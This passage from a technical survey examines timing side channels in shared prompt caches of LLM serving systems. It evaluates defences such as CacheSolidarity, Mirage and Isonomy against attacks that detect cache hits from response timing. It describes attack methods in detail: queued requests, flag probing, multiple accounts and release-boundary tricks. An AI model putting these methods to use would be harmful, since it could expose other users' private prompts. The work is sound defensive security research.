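| User 3 sends the first two pieces, then guesses "Anna Berg" | The first two blocks only | User 3's request computes the rest |

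User 3's guess is correct, but the server stops reusing cached text at the flag because "Anna Berg" belongs to User 1. Reuse would stop at the same place for a wrong guess, so User 3 can't tell whether the guess was right. The rule also prevents harmless reuse. If the third block had held a public document instead of a name, the server would still have had to recompute it for User 3.

Pennas and colleagues report that CacheSolidarity gives up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than per-user isolation. They tested it on real prompts with the private words changed, using ten users and varying amounts of shared text. When users had no text in common, it performed like isolation. On average, it performed within 5% to 10% of full sharing. Its checks take 0.007 milliseconds per request and 32 bytes per cached block, far less than running a detector.

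Pennas and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in the protection. An attacker can always test the first block of a prompt, because no earlier block exists to carry a flag for it. The server would also have reused the block if User 3 had guessed "Anna Berg" before User 2 sent anything. In the test described earlier, a small language model's first guess at private details from the surrounding words was right for 1.5% to 5.0% of prompts with such details, and up to 1.35% had the detail in the first block. Overall, CacheSolidarity protected 96.1% of these prompts, compared with 97.0% for the researchers' version of SafeKV.

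Those percentages measure protection against an attacker who has to guess. Someone who already suspects that a bank has written to Anna Berg needs only one try to check. Sun and Xiao tested this on CacheSolidarity's public code and detected the first cache hit between users with an advantage of 0.979 to 0.983. The advantage was 0.972 with the protection off, so the defence made no difference to this attack.

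### Reading the flags

The flags also give an attacker something to detect. Under the rule above, an attacker could store a suspected text followed by filler, wait, and then send both again from a second account. If a victim has used the suspected text meanwhile, their request leaves a flag at the end of that text, and the server has to recompute the filler. If nobody has used it, the second account gets the filler from the cache. A slower response now indicates that the victim used the text.

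Sun and Xiao read such flags with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98, both from the probe and from the requests queued behind it. They kept the protection on throughout, which is the least favourable setting for the attacker. Before testing, they had to fix a fault in the code that left old flags in place when the engine reused a block's memory for other text. These leftover flags cut off unrelated cache hits at random, which made longer texts harder to detect, but only by destroying the sharing that CacheSolidarity is meant to preserve.

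In the full design, a component called the activator turns the isolation off when timing is too noisy to exploit. The operator first measures how much the TTFTs of hits and misses overlap for each combination of load and prompt length. While the server is running, the activator looks up the overlap for current conditions and isolates text only if it is below a threshold. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter model, a threshold of about 60% was enough to stop every attack. Pennas and colleagues recommend thresholds of 80% to 100% for medical or legal use, 50% to 70% for general use, and 20% to 40% where speed matters most.

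The weak point is that the overlap describes only the probe's own response. In Sun and Xiao's tests at half load, the TTFT of a 1,024-token hit gave an advantage of at most 0.19, which suggests an overlap of around 80%. A threshold of 50% to 70% would then turn the isolation off, even though requests behind the hit still revealed it with an advantage of at least 0.98. They couldn't test this combination because the public code doesn't include the activator. Until someone tests it, an operator who uses CacheSolidarity for anything private should leave the isolation on.

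### What these designs can still be good for

Most of this work set out to stop attackers from reconstructing prompts, which takes many probes. CacheSolidarity interrupts this process. A wrong guess places a flag before the secret, and a right guess places one on the matching block, so the attacker can't extend the match. SafeKV and CachePrune can keep a recognised name out of the shared cache, which also stops attackers from testing for that name.

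Whether the remaining leak is acceptable depends on what a cache hit would reveal. It is of little use to learn that someone is using a popular coding agent, but it could be valuable to learn that they have just uploaded a particular merger agreement. A designer can therefore share text that its owner has published for everyone to use, and keep documents and user input separate, without using a classifier. For the relays described earlier, sharing only the public agent instructions would avoid nearly all the extra input cost of separation.

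## Random delays and padded responses

A provider can also let all customers share the cache and change only when responses leave the server. The GPU still skips the cached work, so throughput doesn't fall as it does with separate caches. Users wait longer instead, and how much longer depends on how the provider chooses the delays.

### Why random delays average out

Suppose a cache hit makes a response 20 milliseconds faster, and the server delays every response by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. If the delays follow a normal distribution, an attacker who times one response has an advantage of 0.38. Averaging 16 measurements reduces the standard deviation to 20/√16 = 5 milliseconds and raises the advantage to 0.95.

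An attacker can't average out the random delay by repeating a probe, because the first probe puts the text into the cache. But a hit also speeds up every request queued behind it, so the attacker can queue several unrelated requests behind a single probe and average their response times, which all include the same speedup but different random delays.

In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao calculate how much protection is left. Their attacker places k short requests in the step before the probe and k in the step after it, then compares the average response times of the two groups. If a miss makes the second group later by s than a hit does, and the delays are normal with standard deviation σ, the advantage is at least

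2Φ( s / (2√(σₑ² + 2σ²/k)) ) − 1.

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and σₑ is the natural variation in the length of the two steps. The random delays contribute σ²/k to the variance of each group's average. As k grows, that contribution shrinks towards zero, leaving only the server's own variation to hide the shift.

On an L40S, a burst of the right size can make a hit cause a shift of a full step, about 156 milliseconds. If σ is 20 milliseconds, each group has one request and the steps vary negligibly, the square root is 28.3 milliseconds and the advantage is 0.994.

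To keep the advantage at or below 0.1 against 16 such requests, σ has to be about eight times the shift. A 1,024-token hit shifts later requests by about 68 milliseconds, so σ would have to be more than half a second. The average delay would have to be longer still, because a server can't send a response before it is ready and so can't use the negative half of a normal distribution.

Exponential delays are never negative, but many of them are close to zero. Among eight responses, at least one will usually have had little delay, so the attacker compares the earliest response in each group instead of the averages. With a mean delay of μ, this gives an advantage of at least

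1 − e^(−ks/(2μ)),

and keeping it to 0.1 against 16 requests takes a mean delay of 38 times the shift.

Sun and Xiao also added exponential delays to response times they had recorded on an idle server. Against an attacker who averaged the responses, the mean delay had to be 9 to 16 times the shift to reduce the advantage to 0.1, which meant 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the size of the shift. A provider would need longer delays against the attacker who compares the earliest responses. Even against the averaging attacker, the delays defeat the purpose of caching for the user, because they average at least nine times the time that a 1,024-token hit saves.

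The proofs assume that the server draws a separate delay for each response. A delay shared by many responses wouldn't average out in the same way, and Sun and Xiao leave open whether a scheme with shared delays could do better.

### The 20-millisecond noise in KVGov

Addagada tested much smaller delays in the simulations for KVGov. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds reduced the success rate of a simulated PromptPeek attack from 100% to 0.3% or 0.5% (the paper gives both figures). Without the noise, every hit in the simulation took 5 milliseconds and every miss took 50. An attacker who sets a cut-off halfway between those times still has an advantage of 0.74 from a single noisy response.

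The simulated attack probably failed because of how Addagada scored it. It counted as a success only if the attacker's timings had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the victim's, and the noise lowered the correlation below that threshold without removing the timing difference between cache hits and misses. A simulated InputSnatch attack still succeeded every time, but noise couldn't have affected it because its attacker learned directly whether a text was in the cache.

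Sun and Xiao applied the same noise to their own recordings. On an idle server, the attacker's advantage stayed between 0.986 and 0.989 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more, and for a 16-token hit when requests were sized to fill whole steps. It fell to 0.67 only for a 256-token hit without such sizing. The shift in that case was 10 milliseconds, half the standard deviation of the noise.

On a busy server, the noise did more to weaken the attack described earlier, which sorts responses into steps by looking for gaps between clusters. The noise blurred the clusters and reduced the attack's advantage to between 0.41 and 0.95. But steps come at a fairly regular interval, which the attacker can work out from the same responses. Assigning each response to a step by that interval restored the advantage to between 0.987 and 1.000 at up to half of capacity.

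### Releasing responses at fixed times

A server can hold every response until the next of a series of fixed times instead of adding noise. Sun and Xiao examine a 2026 proposal of this kind by Fonseca, Brezolin and Nogueira. If the times are 250, 500 and 750 milliseconds after a request arrives, responses that are ready after 130 and 210 milliseconds both leave at 250, and the user can't tell them apart by their timing. If responses are equally likely to be ready at any point in an interval, they wait about 125 milliseconds on average.

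The weak points are the boundaries between intervals. Suppose the response to an attacker's request would be ready after 192 milliseconds if the probe hit and 260 if it missed. The server would send it at 250 milliseconds for a hit and at 500 for a miss, widening the difference from 68 milliseconds to 250. An attacker who knows when intervals end can size a request so that a miss finishes just past a boundary.

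Admitting requests to the queue at fixed intervals has a similar weakness. It spreads out the attacker's burst, so other customers' requests are more likely to disturb it. Sun and Xiao approximated this by spacing out the attacker's requests on a busy server. The advantage fell to between 0.56 and 0.66 for 1,024-token texts with gaps of 5 milliseconds, but was still 0.69 to 0.84 for 4,096-token texts with gaps of 20 milliseconds. On an idle server, no other requests disturb the burst, and gaps of up to 30 milliseconds made no difference.

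A single release time for all responses has no boundaries to exploit. Sun and Xiao accept in *Isonomy* that this hides a probe's own hit completely, even in a service with many instances. But the release time has to be later than the slowest miss on the busiest instance, because no response can be released before it is ready. On an L40S, a service that accepts 16,000-token prompts would have to hold even the answer to a 200-token question for more than a second. The provider still saves GPU time through caching, but users lose all of the speedup and usually wait longer than they would without caching.

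The delay can be shorter if it depends on prompt length, which the attacker already knows. Even so, when Yan and Zhang padded every sensitive request this way on Llama-3-8B, the median TTFT of a cache hit rose from 149 to 417 milliseconds.

### Mirage: padding only after repeated guesses

Yan and Zhang designed Mirage, published in November 2026, to impose that delay only on people who behave like attackers. Anyone reconstructing a hidden text has to try many continuations of the same opening. Mirage counts these continuations and starts padding responses when there are too many.

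For each protected prefix, Mirage stores a hash of every different continuation it has seen. The hash covers everything after the prefix, so changing one word in the middle of a template creates a new continuation, but sending the same prompt again does not. Wrong guesses count as much as right ones. Mirage keeps these hashes in ordinary memory, outside the GPU's cache, so an attacker can't reset the record by filling the cache with other text.

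Each request then updates a risk score. If t seconds have passed since the last request,

new score = old score × 0.995^t + w,

where w is 1 for a new continuation of a sensitive prefix and 0 for a repeat. The operator can also set w to 0 for public text, which Mirage then never pads. The prototype recognises sensitive prefixes from lists of names, medical terms and similar words. Yan and Zhang recommend that a real service treat everything on a private endpoint as sensitive by default, so that a gap in the lists doesn't remove the protection.

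Mirage delays a response when the score is above 1. The first continuation brings the score to exactly 1, so its response isn't delayed. Ten seconds later the score has decayed to 0.95, so a different continuation raises it to 1.95 and Mirage delays the response. A score of 2 takes about 138 seconds without new continuations to fall to 1, at which point repeated prompts are fast again.

This can also slow down honest users. A doctor who asks two different questions about one patient record within a minute gets a delayed answer to the second. Taken literally, the formula delays the second question no matter how long the doctor waits, because a decaying score never reaches zero. A threshold slightly above 1 would avoid that.

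Mirage keeps a separate score for each logged-in user and one joint score for all anonymous traffic. When Yan and Zhang tried a single score for everyone, honest users asking different questions about the same text triggered the padding for 93% of requests, and TTFT rose from 25 to 87 milliseconds. In a simulation, separate scores removed this padding. However, with separate scores, each account can make one guess without padding. Under the threat model, an attacker can have more than one account, and 50 accounts would allow 50 unpadded guesses.

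### Making a hit look like a miss

Once the score is too high, Mirage calculates a plausible response time for a cache miss. It fits the earlier formula, a + bL, to recent misses and uses it to estimate the time for the current prompt. It adds the 97th percentile of recent misses' deviations from the formula, increases the total by 20%, and then adds up to 10 milliseconds of random delay. Mirage sends the response at the resulting time or when it is ready, whichever is later.

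Mirage applies this to both hits and misses, so nearly all hits and about 97% of misses return at the target time. The attacker can learn only from the exceptions. Yan and Zhang prove that the attacker's remaining advantage is at most 3%, plus the error in the estimated distribution of miss times, plus the probability that a hit takes longer than the target time.

A shorter delay would make each hit resemble a typical miss. Yan and Zhang tried this by drawing the target at random from recent miss times, which added an average of 10 milliseconds, compared with 35 when padding to the 97th percentile. But a classifier could then tell hits from misses with an AUC of 0.67, up from 0.53 with the longer padding. The attacker's wrong guesses were slower than typical recent misses, so some padded hits still came back too soon to pass for wrong guesses.

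The server must delay the rest of the answer by as much as the first token. Suppose the first token is ready after 150 milliseconds and another follows every 25, but the server holds the first until 418. The next ten tokens would already be waiting and arrive with it in a burst, which no real cache miss would produce. Mirage instead delays every token by 268 milliseconds, so the gaps between tokens don't change.

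Mirage also defends against attacks that use the order of responses. When several requests under a padded prefix arrive together, it holds their responses until the group is complete or a time limit expires, then releases them in random order.

### Why reconstruction takes many guesses

The threshold relies on the earlier result that an attacker needs at least H(S|P) / C probes. Here H(S|P) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a secret S after a known prefix P, and C is the maximum number of bits one probe can reveal, however well the attacker chooses the guess.

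If a patient has one of 16 equally likely conditions, an attacker needs 4 bits of information to identify it. At 1 bit per probe, that takes at least four probes, and four are enough only if each can rule out half of the remaining conditions. A cache probe tests one condition at a time, so finding the right one takes about eight probes on average. Mirage would answer the first probe at normal speed and pad the responses to the others.

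Padding reduces C. If a padded probe reveals at most 0.06 bits, and the single unpadded one reveals at most 1, the minimum rises from 4 probes to

1 + (4 − 1) / 0.06 = 51.

The argument doesn't help when the attacker needs only one fact. Whether somebody has used a particular document is at most 1 bit of information, and one unpadded probe can reveal it.

### What Yan and Zhang measured

Yan and Zhang repeated their tests of Early Bird, InputSnatch and OPTILEAK with Mirage switched on. Early Bird's success rate fell from as high as 92.4% to at most 0.2%. InputSnatch's fell to at most 0.4% and OPTILEAK's to zero. All three attacks try many candidates under one prefix, which is the behaviour Mirage is designed to detect.

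The table shows the median TTFT of a sensitive request that hits the cache, on Llama-3-8B.

| Defence | First visit by an honest user | During an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 ms | 151 ms |
| Mirage | 150 ms | 418 ms |
| Padding every sensitive request | 417 ms | 416 ms |

Mirage takes about 6 microseconds per request to update and check the score, and uses about 35 MiB of ordinary memory to track 10,000 prefixes. Its benefit is clearest on a busy server. When 64 users shared one sensitive prefix at 16 requests per second, the median TTFT was 542 milliseconds without a defence, 611 with Mirage and 1,858 with separate caches.

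The residual advantage of about 0.06 comes from a classifier that received 20 response times for each text. Yan and Zhang calculated it from the classifier's AUC of 0.53, as 2 × 0.53 − 1. They report the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC, so pure noise would also give a value slightly above 0.5, and some of the 0.06 may not be a real leak.

However, they measured it on the smallest model, where hits are hardest to recognise anyway. Classifiers that also used the gaps between tokens reached an AUC of up to 0.58 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter one. By the same conversion, an AUC of 0.63 gives an advantage of 0.26, which would reduce the 51 probes in the example to 13.

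Mirage leaves the gaps between tokens unchanged, so it is hard to explain why it weakened a classifier that used only those gaps. The classifier recognised hits on the 8-billion-parameter model with an AUC of 0.90 without a defence and 0.53 with Mirage. Yan and Zhang say that padded hits and real misses come from the same level of load, but this doesn't explain why the signal in the gaps would disappear.

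They also adapted Mirage to semantic caches by counting how many different subjects a user asks about in quick succession. With this defence, an attacker choosing among ten medical topics was right only 4% to 13% of the time, down from nearly always. The test used simulated hit and miss times.

### Three objections to Mirage

A co-tenant attacker needs only one probe to learn whether a text is in the cache, and Mirage doesn't pad the first probe. Sun and Xiao raise this objection in *Isonomy*. Yan and Zhang explicitly exclude this case from their threat model, which covers attackers who reconstruct an unknown text, and they don't claim to hide what the first probes reveal. An operator can set the threshold below 1 so that Mirage pads the first probe too, but every first visit by an honest user then takes 417 milliseconds instead of 150.

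An attacker who waits between guesses may get more than one fast guess. Yan and Zhang simulated an attacker whose score returned to zero before every guess, while the victim's text stayed in the cache and the attacker's own guesses did not. This attacker succeeded 76.5% of the time. They consider this combination unrealistic because other customers' requests would push the victim's text out of the cache during the long waits. The text is less certain to be pushed out at a provider that keeps cached text for up to 24 hours, and an attacker with several accounts doesn't have to wait at all.

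The second objection is that Mirage delays the response but doesn't change the GPU's schedule, so other requests on the same instance still benefit from the time a hit saves. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao tested an idealised defence that makes the probe's own response look exactly like a miss. The requests behind it still revealed the hit with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang. They didn't test Mirage itself, but an attacker can fill those other requests with unrelated text that doesn't trigger Mirage's padding.

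Yan and Zhang's threat model doesn't exclude this attack, since it lets the attacker send simultaneous requests and time every response. But their stated goal covers only whether a probe's own response reveals a hit. This gap matters most for a company with one or two instances, because Sun and Xiao tested three commercial services and found no sign that one request affects another's timing.

The third objection applies to services with several instances. Under cache-aware routing, a correct guess may go to a busy instance, where a miss takes 600 milliseconds, while a wrong guess goes to a quiet one, where a miss takes 300. Even if Mirage estimated both times perfectly, the two guesses would still get different response times. The delay has to be based on the instance that would have handled the request without the hit, as Sun and Xiao argue in *Isonomy*.

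The threat model doesn't exclude this case either, but Yan and Zhang tested Mirage only on single-GPU servers. For larger services, they discuss how instances could share risk scores so that an attacker wouldn't get a new allowance on each one, but this would not correct a delay calculated for the wrong queue.

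## Releasing a cache hit when it would have been ready without the cache

In 2025, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* suggested that providers could delay cache hits until they look like misses. It is hard to know how long the miss would have taken, because it never ran. Isonomy, which Sun and Xiao built on vLLM and published in November 2026, is the most complete attempt so far to work this out for every request on a service with several instances. By default, it treats each request as a separate trust domain but still lets requests from all accounts reuse one another's cached text.

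### The miss twin

Customers can put requests that are allowed to reveal information about one another into a sharing group. If a request's own group has cached the matching text, the hit is "visible" and the response comes back fast, as usual. If only requests outside the group have cached it, the hit is "hidden" and Isonomy has to conceal it.

Isonomy decides when to release a cache hit by comparing the request with its "miss twin", a hypothetical copy that arrives at the same moment among the same other requests but can reuse only its own group's cache. Suppose a user sends a 10,000-token prompt. Their group has cached the first 2,000 tokens, and a request from another group has cached the first 9,000. The server computes only the last 1,000 tokens, but the twin would have computed 8,000, so the server holds the response until those 8,000 would have been finished.

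The other requests in this comparison keep their own cache hits, so the twin waits in the shorter queue that caching makes possible. Users still get faster service than they would without a cache, but they get no extra speed from their own hidden hits.

A server can't release a token before it is ready, so hits and misses can have the same timing only if the server releases both as late as the slower of the two. Sun and Xiao prove that this is also enough. In the earliest schedule that works, the release time at each percentile is the later of the hit's and the miss's ready times at that percentile. A hit is normally ready first, so the server can usually release misses almost as soon as they are ready.

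Delaying each request by its own twin's predicted time adds much less latency than using a common release time. In a replay of recorded traffic, Sun and Xiao compared rules under which 5% to 9% of hits were not ready by their release time. A single release time for all requests added 1.95 seconds on average, a separate one for each range of load added 0.83 seconds, and the twin's predicted time added 0.17 seconds.

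### Choosing the twin's instance

The twin's time also depends on its queue, which was the third objection to Mirage. Suppose cache-aware routing sends a correct guess to instance A, where a miss would take 800 milliseconds, and a wrong guess to instance B, where a miss takes 600. Holding the hit until 800 milliseconds would reveal that the two guesses went to different instances.

Isonomy's gateway, which receives and routes requests, avoids this by first applying the provider's routing rule as if the hidden text were not in any cache. In the example, this places the twin on B. The gateway may still run the request on A to use the hit, but it releases the response after 600 milliseconds. In the security tests, hits that ran on a different instance from their twin made up 34% to 37% of reused tokens on two instances and 78% on eight.

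To test whether this matters, Sun and Xiao removed the rule and calculated the twin's time on the instance where the request actually ran. They took the second of two instances out of service for three seconds in every five. The victim's request ran on the first instance, and the attacker sent a probe just as the second returned to service, nearly idle. The attacker detected hits with an advantage of 0.39 to 0.46 at all four load levels. When the twin's time was calculated on the correct instance, the advantage was about −0.01. In a further test without the rule, probes sent 0.2 seconds earlier, when only the first instance could take them, gave an advantage of only 0.06.

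Under steady load, removing the rule made no detectable difference, partly because requests that missed the cache usually went to the victim's instance anyway. The leak is therefore greatest when queue lengths differ sharply, for example just after a provider adds an instance. Sun and Xiao created such a moment, but a real attacker would have to find one.

### Prediction mode

Isonomy has two ways to find out when the twin would have been ready. Prediction mode calculates the time, using the fact that a first-come-first-served scheduler is largely predictable. From the requests already sent to an instance, the gateway can work out in which step the twin would have started and which tokens would have shared each of its steps. It then estimates the duration of each step as

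d = a₀ + a₁N + a₂ Σ nᵢ(sᵢ + nᵢ/2).

Here N is the number of tokens in the step, and piece i of a prompt has nᵢ tokens starting at position sᵢ. The last term covers attention, because each token in piece i attends to about sᵢ + nᵢ/2 earlier tokens on average. The constants come from measurements on the same hardware, and a running correction adjusts for each instance. The remaining error had a standard deviation of 2.2 to 2.4 milliseconds per step. The twin's predicted ready time, B, is the time it would have waited in the queue plus the predicted times of its steps.

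The approach comes from a website defence in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, by Zhang, Askarov and Myers. The defence held each web response until a time predicted from public information, and made later predictions longer whenever a response was late. Pages took about 30% longer to load, and at most 850 bits leaked over 100,000 requests. That limit is useful for protecting a long secret, but 850 bits could answer 850 yes-or-no questions about what is in a cache. Isonomy instead limits the advantage from each probe.

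### Why a small prediction error matters

The obvious rule is to release misses when they are ready and delay hits so that their release times have the same distribution. But if the predictions are off by β milliseconds and the miss times have a standard deviation of ς, the attacker's advantage is about

0.4 × β / ς.

With a spread of 10 milliseconds, an error of 5 milliseconds gives an advantage of 0.2. Keeping the advantage to 0.05 requires an error of no more than about 1 millisecond at that spread, or 4 milliseconds at a spread of 30 milliseconds.

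Prediction mode therefore applies a randomised gate to hits and misses alike. The first token leaves at

max(Y, V),

where Y is when it is ready and V is when the gate opens. The server calculates V from B and a random draw, without using the hidden hit. Suppose B is 400 milliseconds after the request arrives, half of comparable misses are ready by then, and 99% are ready by 423. The gate opens somewhere between those two times. If it opens at 415, the responses leave as follows.

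| Request | Ready | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 120 ms | 415 ms |
| Typical miss | 405 ms | 415 ms |
| Slow miss | 419 ms | 419 ms |

The release at 419 milliseconds doesn't identify a miss, because a hit would also have left then if the gate had opened at 419. To make such releases equally common in both cases, Isonomy chooses the gate's distribution as follows. Let F be the share of misses ready by a given time and G the probability that the gate has opened by then. Isonomy sets

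G = ε / (1 − F).

A hit is already waiting, so it has left by the attacker's chosen cut-off time if the gate has opened by then, which has probability G. A miss must also be ready by then, which has probability F, so it has left with probability F × G. The difference is G × (1 − F) = ε, whatever the cut-off. With ε = 0.01, the setting in the tests, the attacker's advantage is at most 0.01 if the estimate of F is correct and every hit is ready before the gate can open.

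The gate is also less sensitive to prediction errors than exact matching. If predictions in the example are 5 milliseconds too early and the miss times are normally distributed, about 3% of misses are ready after the gate's latest opening time, so the advantage is about 0.03, compared with 0.2 for exact matching. In a replay, Sun and Xiao tested both rules against an observer who knew every predicted time, which no real customer does. For 7,168-token hits, the advantage was 0.057 with exact matching and 0.018 with the gate. The gate delayed the average miss by 20 milliseconds.

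A request sent to another instance to use a hidden hit can still finish later than its twin would have, because it may get stuck in a longer queue. The gateway uses such a hit only if it covers at least 1,024 tokens and both predictions, with a safety margin, show that it will be ready first. Otherwise it runs the request as a miss on the twin's instance and gives up the saving.

### Execution mode

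Execution mode runs the twin's schedule instead of predicting how long it would take. A virtual request joins the queue in the twin's place and reserves the positions of the tokens that the real request skips. Isonomy lets another waiting request compute its own tokens in these positions, because leaving them empty would shorten the steps and reveal the hit, and recomputing the cached text would save no computation. Isonomy releases the response to the hit when the twin's last step ends.

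For example, suppose a cache hit lets one request skip 3,000 tokens while a waiting request needs 2,200 computed. The GPU uses the reserved space to process those 2,200 tokens and 800 dummy tokens, which belong to nobody's prompt. The time spent on the dummy tokens is wasted.

The substitute has to start at the same position in its prompt as the skipped text, because tokens further into a prompt take longer to compute. When every request is isolated, the reserved space starts at position zero, so the substitute must compute its prompt from the beginning even if the cache already holds part of it. This limits the gain. If 60 of every 100 prompt tokens come from the cache, ordinary sharing serves 100 tokens for every 40 it computes, or 2.5 times as many as a server without reuse. Execution mode fills the 60 reserved positions with substitute tokens, so it serves at most 160 tokens for every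 100 it computes, or 1.6 times as many.

Suitable substitutes are also scarce. In the workload made up mostly of conversations, they accounted for 10% of the tokens computed, while dummies accounted for 39%. The gateway can find more candidates by holding every incoming request, for up to half a second in the tests, but this adds to everyone's delay.

Sun and Xiao ran the scheduler's code on the same request arrivals with and without a hidden cache hit. When only dummy tokens filled the reserved space, the timing of every request was identical in all 12,673 scenarios, but this setting saves no computation. With substitutes, a hit delayed the first token of the request under test by one to three steps in 28 of 9,673 scenarios. Most of these delays occurred only because two requests were due to leave the gateway at exactly the same moment.

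Substitution also lets some requests overtake others, so an attacker could send a bait request that fits the space a hit would leave and check whether it returns early. The attacker's estimated advantage was at most 0.027. One of nine upper bounds slightly exceeded what noise would normally produce, so a small leak remains possible.

### How well Isonomy hid hits

In the main tests, each instance ran Llama-3.1-8B on its own L40S GPU, and every request was isolated. A victim sent a long prefix from a new account, and an attacker then probed for it once from another account. The table shows the attacker's estimated advantage from the probe's own TTFT.

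| Cached text | Instances | No defence | Prediction mode | Execution mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,168 tokens | 2 | 0.210 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| 7,168 tokens | 4 | 0.184 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 7,168 tokens | 8 | 0.170 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| 16,384 tokens | 2 | 0.980 | −0.016 | 0.006 |
| 16,384 tokens | 4 | 0.937 | −0.004 | −0.030 |
| 16,384 tokens | 8 | 0.929 | 0.068 | −0.020 |

The main result, an advantage of at most 0.07 with Isonomy compared with up to 0.98 without it, comes from the longer texts. These tests had only 143 to 243 probes per case with Isonomy on, so the 95% upper bounds ranged from 0.10 to 0.18, no higher than noise alone could produce. The 7,168-token tests had thousands of probes and upper bounds between 0.02 and 0.045, but they were less demanding because varying load hid much of the signal even without a defence. The 2,048-token tests provide little evidence about Isonomy's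 protection, because the same classifier couldn't detect those hits on the unprotected servers either.

The results are stronger evidence against a large leak than against a small, consistent one. When Sun and Xiao shifted half of a set of recorded misses by 20 milliseconds, their classifiers detected the change in only 7% to 14% of trials. The same shift would be easier to detect on a quiet server, where times vary less.

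Prediction mode also protected users who shared an account with the attacker. The upper bound for 7,168-token texts was 0.069, compared with 0.263 when the server only isolated accounts from each other.

Sun and Xiao also replayed Mirage's rules on recordings from two instances. The first probe, which Mirage doesn't pad, had an upper bound of 0.257, compared with 0.029 for padded probes. Padding every prefix from the start would have delayed responses by 1.60 seconds on average, compared with about 0.17 seconds for prediction mode. Mirage pads to a high percentile of recent miss times, so when load varies, its delay has to cover much longer queues than the one a request faces.

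### What it cost in speed

Holding a finished response uses no GPU time, so prediction mode loses throughput only through the cache hits it doesn't use. Sun and Xiao measured throughput on two instances, using their two artificial workloads and a public record of chatbot conversations from Mooncake, a serving system built around the KV cache. The figures are relative to full sharing without protection.

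| Workload | Prediction mode | Execution mode | No reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly conversations | 0.984 | 0.480 | 0.381 |
| More shared documents | 0.977 | 0.518 | 0.434 |
| Mooncake conversations | 0.984 | 0.770 | 0.720 |

Prediction mode outperformed account isolation, even though prediction mode isolates every request. Account isolation achieved 0.945 and 0.802 on the first two workloads. In the conversation workload, prediction mode held hits for an average of 340 milliseconds and misses for 19. It added at most 0.25 seconds to the 90th-percentile TTFT on any workload.

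The delay matters more when the latency target is strict. Sun and Xiao measured goodput on eight instances as the highest request rate at which 90% of requests received their first token within the target. The table compares this goodput with that of full sharing at the same target.

| Workload | Latency target | Prediction mode | Execution mode | No reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More shared documents | 0.75–1.5 s | 0.87–0.94 | 0.48 at 1.5 s | at most 0.53 |
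| Mooncake conversations | 0.75–1.5 s | 0.94–0.99 | 0.73 at 1.5 s | 0.76–0.80 |

With many shared documents, prediction mode beat account isolation only at targets of one second or more. On the Mooncake traffic with a 1.5-second target, execution mode did worse than no cache, although its maximum throughput was higher. Higher throughput doesn't help if holding requests at the gateway makes too many of them miss the target.

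Execution mode is much more useful when few hits need hiding. When Sun and Xiao put each conversation in its own sharing group, dummy tokens fell to 4% of the tokens computed and throughput matched full sharing. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that operators using execution mode should group each user's conversation turns.

Prediction mode may lose more on very large services. For a simulated service of 4,096 instances, where 76% of prompt tokens would be reusable, Sun and Xiao estimate that it would keep 85% to 86% of full sharing's throughput. At heavier load, prediction mode also has to allow for larger prediction errors, so it skips more hits on other instances. Execution mode doesn't depend on predictions for its release times, and it finds more substitutes in longer queues. At heavy load, it could therefore be faster than prediction mode unless about 65% or more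 of the tokens are reusable.

### Where Isonomy applies

Isonomy is meant for services with low load visibility, where customers can't detect one another's work from the timing of their own requests. It hides a cache hit only in the timing of the response that uses it. It may therefore not protect a company with one to four instances, where Sun and Xiao detected hits from the timing of requests queued behind the ones that hit the cache.

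It also covers only instances dedicated to prefill, not those that mix prefill and decode, as vLLM does by default. If separate machines handle decode, they must not receive the request before its first token is released, and the delay before they start on it must depend only on prompt length. In a test with one machine for each stage, an attacker who used the timing of every token had an advantage of at most 0.067 under prediction mode.

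The step-duration model needs new measurements for each combination of model and hardware. Remeasuring worked for a 32-billion-parameter model spread over pairs of A100s, where the upper bounds for prediction mode were at most 0.043. Mixture-of-experts models also need separate timings for different kinds of text, or dummy tokens that activate the same experts. With these changes, prediction mode kept 88% to 99% of full sharing's goodput on one such model, and execution mode kept 66% to 84%.

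Delaying the response is pointless if the service reports the hit in another way. xAI's *Prompt Caching* documentation shows a usage report with 98 of 125 prompt tokens served from the cache. OpenAI discounts cached input by up to 95%, so the bill could also reveal a hit. Isonomy reports and charges for the tokens its twin would have used, and rate limits must follow the same rule. Customers pay the full price for text that only a stranger has cached, and the provider keeps the saving. They can still get the discount on their own repeated text by putting those requests in a sharing group.

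Isonomy doesn't hide small changes that caching can make to the answer itself. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* found that cached requests to OpenAI's embedding service returned slightly different numbers from uncached ones. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) ran 80 agent tasks with and without prefix caching, one request at a time. Caching changed the agent's course of action in 36.2% of tasks at 16-bit precision and 75.0% at four-bit precision. Repeated runs without caching were always identical.

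An attacker who knows the expected uncached answer might therefore recognise a hit from its wording. This would be harder on a busy service, because batching also changes answers. To close this channel, an operator needs the cached and uncached calculations to give exactly the same result, which a batch-invariant engine doesn't automatically guarantee.

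## How much speed users can keep when little or nothing leaks

Isonomy gives users shorter queues but no extra speed from their own hidden hits. Sun and Xiao prove in *Where the Savings Go* that every design has a limit of this kind, because if other customers' text makes a user's responses noticeably faster, the user can also learn something about what those customers sent.

### What it means for nothing to leak

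The proof compares two versions of the same traffic. In one, an account sends texts that other accounts also send. In the other, it sends random text of the same length. The other accounts run the same programs in both versions. A service is secure at level ε if no group of other accounts can tell the two versions apart with an advantage above ε.

The other accounts can pool everything the service returns to them, as long as they stay within the provider's rate limits. The condition must hold for every possible mix of traffic, even on a server with no other customers. It is stricter than Mirage's goal, which covers only the probe's own response. Meeting the condition hides which texts an account shares with others, but not that the account was active or how much it sent.

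The idea goes back to noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* in 1982. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see. Sun and Xiao apply this to cached text but allow a small difference in probabilities, ε, whereas the original definition allows none.

### A benefit is also a signal

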